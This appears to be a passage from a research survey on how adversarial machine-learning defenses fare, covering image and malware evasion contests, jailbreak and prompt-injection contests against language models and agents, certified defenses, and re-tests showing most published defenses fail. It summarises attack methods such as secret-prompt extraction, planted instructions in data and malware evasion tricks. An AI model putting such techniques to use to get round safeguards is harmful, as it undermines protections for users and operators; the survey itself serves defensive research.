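The organizers ranked defenses by their average accuracy across attacks, which numbered 145, judging by the published totals. The one attack that cut the winner's accuracy to 11.8% therefore lowered its average by only about 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues released their baseline after the first round, so other teams could attack it with full access, which probably explains its very low worst-case accuracy.

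The two leading defenses failed against attackers with full access. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy of random resizing and padding to 0.0%. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of the published version of the winning defense to 0%. The contest had measured resistance to programs written without access to the defense, which was a reasonable test only of transfer attacks.

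### A contest that seems never to have opened

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed rules much closer to a real test of security. A defense would label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have the code and weights and could submit any picture, if human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. One confident mistake would break the defense. The first defense to last 90 days would win half the prize pool, whose size the organizers had not yet fixed. To stop a defense from always abstaining, the rules required it to correctly label 80% of a private set of clean images.

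The contest opened with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues expected it to attract "uninteresting defenses" that worked only against those attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network with 100% accuracy against all three. According to the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers were checking the entry and preparing to launch the main contest as of April 2020. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a page in the software index Ecosyste.ms, showed in July 2024 that the code had not changed since September 2020. The main contest seems never to have started, so the 100% accuracy applies only to fixed attacks.

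### Malware contests

A yearly malware contest began in 2019, and Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* gives the first year's rules. Contestants had full access to three detectors and had to modify 50 malicious programs to evade them without breaking the programs. The top prize was a graphics card. Two of the detectors flagged more than half of all harmless files, so a malicious program could evade them only if they rated it less suspicious than most harmless files.

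In 2020 the organizers hid two of the three detectors and let outsiders submit defenses. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports about 60 registrations but only two valid defenses. Five people got past at least one detector. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who had submitted one of the detectors, got past all three by encoding the malware as ordinary-looking text and adding unused entries to the program's list of imported functions. The organizers first declared another contestant the winner, then found that for five days their system had accepted modified programs that crashed.

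More than 120 people registered for the 2021 contest, and six defenses qualified by flagging fewer than 1% of harmless files. The attack phase ran for six weeks, by the dates in Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). For the first time, nobody achieved a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that almost 90,000 submissions evaded the top detectors less than 0.2% of the time. That rate counts every failed attempt, so it is close to meaningless for someone spreading malware, who cares about how many programs eventually get through. The leading contestants each got 25 to 32 malicious programs past all the detectors, and the winner needed only 600 queries.

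### Contests and bounties for language models

HackAPrompt, an early contest for language models, drew about 2,800 people in 2023, who sent more than 600,000 prompts to three models. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, by Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, describes a two-phase contest they organized. Teams first built defenses to stop a model from revealing a secret string in its instructions, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defenses. Attackers bypassed every defense at least once.

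Later contests targeted agents and paid more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with 44 simulated scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and over 60,000 succeeded. Prizes shape what attackers look for. Nasr and colleagues ran a 500-person contest that offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and a contestant could take the prize from another by finding a shorter one.

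*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in data. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Across 271,588 chats, they submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission, and a company could quote either. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, though users may have it on.

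Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, are the best-known example of a defense that survived a public contest for a while. From August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. But that version refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic put a less restrictive version online. Within about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

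The first result represents an average of about 16 hours of work per person. It shows that people with that much time and those incentives didn't find a universal jailbreak, which is useful if the expected attacker is an amateur who gives up quickly. It provides little evidence about a specialist who works on the problem for six months, or one who would rather keep a jailbreak than sell it for $15,000.

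### What cryptographers do differently

*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report on another image contest, compares testing a network with testing a cipher, since a network can seem robust just because attacks on it fail for trivial reasons. Cryptographers have faced this problem for much longer. The rule that only the key should be secret, which Carlini and colleagues borrowed for their guidelines, goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing harm.

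A network's weights work poorly as a secret key. In the MNIST challenge, an attacker without access to the weights trained three copies of the network from the public code, and adversarial examples made against those copies cut the original's accuracy to 93.54%. Replacing leaked weights requires retraining, and the new network may share the old one's weaknesses.

Cryptographers also define security against every attacker within a resource limit, including attackers who use methods nobody has invented. A common definition for encryption describes a game:

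1. The attacker picks two messages of equal length.
2. The defender encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin flip, and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

A scheme is secure for a time limit t and a small number δ if

$$\Pr[\text{attacker guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta \quad \text{for every attacker running in time at most } t .$$

Robust accuracy, by contrast, covers only the attacks an evaluator ran. Cryptographers can rarely prove the inequality outright. They usually prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a particular problem, such as factoring very large numbers, on which mathematicians have made limited progress for decades. Nobody has given a similar proof for fooling a typical image classifier.

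Cryptographers state the strength of a cipher as the work needed to break it. Finding a 128-bit key by brute force takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user. Classifier defenses have no comparable setting, since slowing down the network to slow an attack also slows it for the defender.

The numbers are hard to compare exactly, but the gap is enormous. In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on AES-128, the most widely used cipher, that takes about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations. Cryptographers count this as an academic break because it is faster than trying every key. A machine performing 10¹⁸ of these operations per second would need about 3 trillion years to complete the attack.

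The attack on k-Winners-Take-All, one of the most computationally demanding attacks on an image classifier, took 2 million evaluations per image, or about 2²¹. A small image network performs roughly 2²⁹ arithmetic operations per evaluation, so the attack takes about 2⁵⁰ operations, which one graphics processor can do in minutes. Acceptable failure rates also differ. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under attack, whereas a cipher that revealed one message in a billion would be unusable.

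### Years of open analysis, and SIKE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several cryptographic standards through public competitions. In 1997 it asked for a replacement for an ageing cipher. Fifteen candidates met its rules, and cryptographers attacked them publicly. NIST cut the list to five in 1999 and chose the winner, now called AES, in 2000. Entrants had to publish complete specifications and had an incentive to break one another's designs.

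In a later competition, for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, NIST accepted 69 candidates in 2017. One was SIKE, which built on a 2011 key-exchange method by David Jao and Luca De Feo. SIKE hid the secret in a mathematical map between two curves, but the public key also had to include where the map sent certain points. Cryptographers had wondered whether this revealed too much, but for years nobody could fully exploit it. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version of SIKE.

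On July 5, 2022, NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret key. On a single processor core, the attack broke SIKE's smallest proposed version, which its designers had meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour, and the largest in less than a day. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a digital signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop.

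Experts studied SIKE for eleven years and missed an attack that runs in an hour, so a scheme can look strong until the day it is broken. A few months of survival therefore does not prove that a classifier defense is robust. But SIKE failed before NIST had standardized it, and NIST had already selected a different method for the same purpose. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

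### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes closest to a cryptographic proof because its guarantee covers all attacks within a budget, including unknown ones. Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, is the version that scales to large networks. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p_A the probability of the top label under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no l2 change smaller than

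$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, and putting in that value gives the simpler form R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat". On the normal curve, 90% of the probability lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so R = 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32.

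The proof considers the worst network that labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Shifting the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. This does the most damage if a flat boundary separates "cat" from the other labels and the copies move straight towards it. The boundary then lies 0.32 from the centre of the copies. After a shift of 0.25, 61% of the copies are still on the "cat" side. After a shift of 0.32, exactly half are, and any larger shift changes the majority. A real network's boundary is usually less unfavourable, so the answer often survives larger changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

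The certificate leaves out a good deal.

- It guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is right. If the network calls a dog a cat, the certificate protects the mistake.
- It covers one distance. An l2 radius of 0.32 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees protection against l∞ changes of only about 1.5 levels out of 255, and it says nothing useful about rotations or a sticker on a sign.
- Nobody knows p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error for each image. Even if every copy agreed, that sample could certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.
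- Noise makes images harder to classify, so a larger σ certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy.
- The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in 2022 that rounding errors in a computer can invalidate certificates.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each colour value by about a third of one level. Unlike this certificate, a cryptographic proof rests on an unproven assumption about a hard problem, but it covers every message and every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

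### Planning for attacks that succeed

Security engineers assume that attackers will get past any single defense. Elastic's contest announcement argues that products need several layers because an attacker can bypass any one component with enough work. The layers should also limit the damage from a successful attack, as agent designs do when they restrict what planted text can authorize.

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published a mathematical argument for this attitude. According to NIST, where he works, the argument implies that some prompt can always get past an AI system's guardrails. The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by Gregory Chaitin, and Vassilev sets it out in these steps:

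1. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Take a large number n and the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program is short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million).
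4. If the program ever found such a prompt, a program much shorter than n bits would have output it, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, although it is often true.

From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The conclusion doesn't follow. The statement the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter never has to prove anything about compression to block harmful prompts. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail already stops the prompts in the proof. A system that accepts only ten approved questions would satisfy every step of the proof, yet no other prompt could get past it.

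He extends the result to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. A complete list of forbidden prompts for such a system is possible in principle but would be too long to be practical, which is a serious limit but not a logical one. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), found that implicit assumptions limit the use of some theorems of this kind.

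*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the narrower result that no guardrail that inspects programs before an agent runs them can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and also let every other program through. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. A designer can still choose a guardrail that blocks all of them, but it will also block some safe programs. Language-model filters face the same trade-off between missed attacks and refused requests, though mostly because language is vague.

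The contests support Vassilev's practical advice independently of the theorem. NIST's announcement lists three parts: red teams that search constantly for new adversarial prompts, guardrail updates after each discovery, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Help Net Security, in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who wants every change to a model or prompt to trigger a set of attacks automatically.

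Automatic reruns catch old attacks that start working again, but because those attacks are static, they can't show that a patch stops anything new. Recurring contests can help because they let attackers respond to each round of fixes, which a single contest with a closing date doesn't. Gray Swan, the company behind several of the agent contests, held its prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has added a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them.

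## How often published defenses fail

Contests test a few defenses against many attackers. The best evidence on how often defenses fail in general comes from studies in which one team re-tested several defenses.

| Study | How the team chose defenses | Tested | Fell | What counted as a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | The first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | 10 | 10 | An altered image fools the classifier and passes the detector |
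| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Every ICLR 2018 paper claiming white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | 6, and 1 partly | Accuracy far below the claim, under the paper's own threat model |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea | 13 | 13 | Accuracy well below the published figure |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | A varied set of recent test-time defenses | 9 | 9 | Accuracy below the published figure |
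| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known language-model defenses of four types | 12 | 12 | A high attack success rate, above 90% for most |

Of the 53 defenses, 51 fell at least partly. The two exceptions, both from 2018, were forms of adversarial training.

The studies use different standards for calling a defense broken. Carlini and Wagner got adversarial images past all ten detectors they tested in 2017, but judged that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Tramèr and colleagues did not aim to reduce accuracy to zero, but most of the thirteen defenses they tested ended up no better than a baseline model.

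The number of broken defenses in the 2022 batch depends heavily on what counts as a break. Five of the nine defenses lost more than ten points of accuracy in the re-test, and five were no more robust than the same network without the defense. Only one defense belongs to both groups, so the count is nine if meeting either criterion is enough, five under each criterion alone, and one if both are required. The definition also matters in Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack study, where nearly every network scored below its published figure but only about a quarter fell short by more than ten points.

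Researchers have also broken defenses singly, among them defensive distillation, adversarial logit pairing, AI-Guardian, Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere".

### Why these counts aren't a failure rate

Suppose a share p of all published defenses would fall to a competent attacker, and someone draws twelve at random. All twelve fall with probability p¹². If they do all fall, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that gives this result less than a 5% chance:

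$$p^{12} \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78 .$$

All twelve language-model defenses failed, but they weren't a random sample. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defenses of different types and left out CaMeL and similar designs because their attack would have failed in most cases. The same result from a random sample would put the true failure rate above about 78%. Adding the other batches in which every defense failed gives 44 defenses and a bound of 93%, but that sample isn't random either.

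Expert judgement alone could lead to every chosen defense being broken. If only 60% of defenses were breakable, but an experienced attacker who read the papers could pick a breakable one 98% of the time, the attacker would break all twelve chosen defenses with probability 0.98¹², or 78%. Attackers who look for signs of gradient masking before choosing a target are doing roughly this.

Selective reporting adds a second bias. An expert who spends a month on a defense and fails to break it has little to publish, since the failure may only mean the attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by reporting on every defense they picked, but nobody knows how many failed attempts by others went unpublished.

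Selection could also make the table understate how often published defenses fail. Most of the image defenses in it had passed peer review, often at a leading conference, and their designers may have tested them more carefully than the designers of an average preprint. The defenses that nobody attacks could be worse.

These problems affect the 2018 batch least, because Athalye and colleagues examined every eligible paper at one conference. They broke seven of the nine defenses at least partly. If those nine were a random sample of the defenses from that period, the same kind of calculation gives a failure rate above about 45%. This lower bound is a weaker claim than the observed rate of 78% but a more trustworthy one, though it describes defenses from eight years ago.

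### The papers nobody has re-tested

Carlini and colleagues came closest to a census of published defenses while building *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests language models as attackers. To find defenses to include, they filtered almost every paper posted over ten years to arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Start with ten years of papers | 612,495 |
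| A simple text classifier keeps those on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o keeps possible defenses | 1,652 |
| The researchers keep distinct defenses with public code | 211 |
| The researchers get the code to run | 46 |

The middle figures are rough. Carlini and colleagues preferred false positives to missed defenses, so some of the 1,652 papers don't propose a defense. The drop to 211 reflects both missing code and the removal of near-duplicates, including most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Those variants fail least often, so a failure rate among the remaining papers would overstate the rate for all defenses.

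Only 22% of the 211 papers had code that ran after a few hours of work. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. A team that spent longer would presumably have got more of the code running, but a reviewer or a company choosing a defense is unlikely to spend that time.

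Research in neighbouring fields is also often hard to reproduce. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied machine-learning papers from the four top security conferences, which took over eight person-years according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that 40% of the nearly 750 papers came with code or data and 44% of those packages ran, so about 18% of the papers had a working package. Committees that check submitted code made no statistically significant difference.

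Links to code and data also stop working. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), which covers research on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, found code or data online for 59 of 104 papers. Links for two more papers worked when the researchers first checked but not when they tried to download the files, because the links came from a hosting service for anonymous peer review whose links expire.

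Published breaks cover only a small part of the literature. Carlini and colleagues count "over thirty" peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Even if half of the 1,652 papers were not defenses, these broken defenses would be around 4% of the rest. Leaderboards and routine AutoAttack runs cover some others. The literature also grows quickly. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defenses published since the start of 2018.

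The benchmark gives a rough estimate that doesn't depend on which defenses attackers choose to target. The strongest language-model agent broke 21% of the benchmark's research implementations, and better attackers would probably break more. The true rate could still be lower, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or run them with poor settings, and their pass mark differs from what each paper claimed.

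### How long defenses last

Many of the known breaks came quickly. Athalye and colleagues published theirs in February 2018, before the conference that had accepted the defenses took place. Five of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in February 2020 have 2020 publication dates. But BaRT, the defense built on 25 random transformations, lasted three years before it was broken.

How long a published defense lasts before it is broken depends more on attackers' attention than on the defense itself, since a defense that nobody attacks is never broken. Measuring lifetimes properly would require choosing a set of defenses in advance, attacking them at regular intervals and recording the failed attacks as well.

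Later papers sometimes use a defense's original robustness score after stronger attacks have lowered it. Habibi and colleagues did this with DiffPure, and Bunzel did it when ranking a MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10. Two cases are too few to show how common this is.

It is also unclear how much of this research reaches products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models in tests on misidentifying people and getting past content filters. The companies either use no defense against this technique, which dates from 2016, or use defenses that don't work well.

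### Why the original tests miss the failures

Designers test their own defenses, often badly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini planted adversarial examples in thirteen published defenses and checked whether the attack from each original paper could find them. In eleven cases, it couldn't do so reliably. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and the team broke the other two with stronger attacks. Because most of the thirteen were already known to fail, this result doesn't measure how common weak tests are, but it does show that reviewers could have caught these without inventing a new attack.

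Designers can publish a broken defense in good faith. They want it to work, so they tend to stop attacking it when their attacks fail, whereas an outsider keeps going until one succeeds. Carlini and colleagues also point out in their 2019 guidelines that people have tuned existing attacks and their default settings on existing defenses, so these attacks may well work poorly on a new one.

Adaptive testing became much more common, but defenses kept failing. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that designers had tried an adaptive attack on almost none of the defenses in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all thirteen defenses in the 2020 batch were broken. The 2017 and 2018 figures are based on the batches in the table above, not the whole literature. The shares also depend on what counts as an adaptive attack, since all nine papers from 2018 had claimed that their defenses withstood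 adaptive attackers.

Nasr and colleagues think language model defenses are tested less well against adaptive attacks than image defenses were a decade earlier, because designers reuse fixed lists of known jailbreaks or run generic attacks without adapting them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defense.

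Peer review may favor weakly tested defenses. If two defenses each have a true robust accuracy of 45%, one team might run a strong attack and report 45%, while the other runs a weak attack and reports 60%. A reviewer who sees only the papers will probably prefer the second, so weak tests will be more common in accepted papers than in submitted ones. This is an inference, without direct evidence about reviewers. But all 22 defenses in the 2018 and 2020 batches had passed review at leading conferences, and 20 of them were at least partly broken.

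The defenses in the 2020 batch failed even though every designer had published code or supplied it on request, so missing code does not explain those failures. Missing code can still delay the discovery of a flaw, because an attacker first has to rebuild the defense, as Athalye and colleagues did for their 2018 batch.

Few people have a reason to test published defenses. Carlini and colleagues observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight or more at once. Zhang (2026) seems to find the opposite in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Across the bibliographies of 16 survey papers, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, and at security conferences the counts were 189 and 90. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because one success on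 one model is enough, while a defense has to hold everywhere.

The two observations are compatible if journals and conferences reward new attacks but not retesting old defenses. Zhang's ratio also varies by venue, with slightly more defense papers than attack papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which accepted most of the image defenses in the table. The counts depend on the surveys' topics as well. One survey of black-box attacks cites 34 times as many attacks as defenses.

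### Other kinds of machine-learning defense

Nasr and colleagues list similar failures in four related fields. Backdoor defenses look for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, poisoning defenses protect training from corrupted data, and unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. The fourth field is defense against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They cite six papers from 2024 on unlearning alone, but they do not count the methods that survived.

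The best-documented parallel is in membership inference. Two early defenses were reported to reduce the attack to little better than guessing, but *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that such evaluations had severely underestimated the risk, partly because they ignored attackers who know about the defense. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied five later defenses and found that evaluators also erred by averaging the attack's success over everyone. Suppose an attack identifies 10 people out of 10,000 with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, which looks like perfect privacy even though those 10 people have no privacy.

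Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, find that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, so a strong defense may reduce accuracy for little benefit. Gilmer and colleagues similarly questioned whether tiny pixel changes are a realistic threat. If they are right, a broken defense in this field does less harm, but its published figures are still wrong.

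Malware detection has a slightly better record, again because of adversarial training. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) re-tested eight defenses. Two adversarially trained ones did better when the attacker could change only a few features, but with no limit on changes, the attack succeeded against them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. With images, an unlimited budget is used only to check that the attack works, but a malware writer can change many features at once, so the unlimited figures may be closer to the real threat.

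Defenses with proofs have the best record in any of these fields. The privacy counterpart of a certified classifier is DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise, which provably limits what any membership attack can learn. Aerni and colleagues used a well-tuned version as their baseline. An attacker can't refute a correct proof, but can still exploit a bug in the code or a bound too loose to protect anyone. Tuning DP-SGD for high accuracy often produces a loose bound. The batch studies don't show how often defenses with proofs fail in these ways, because the 2018 study left out the two it found and the others concentrated on defenses without proofs.
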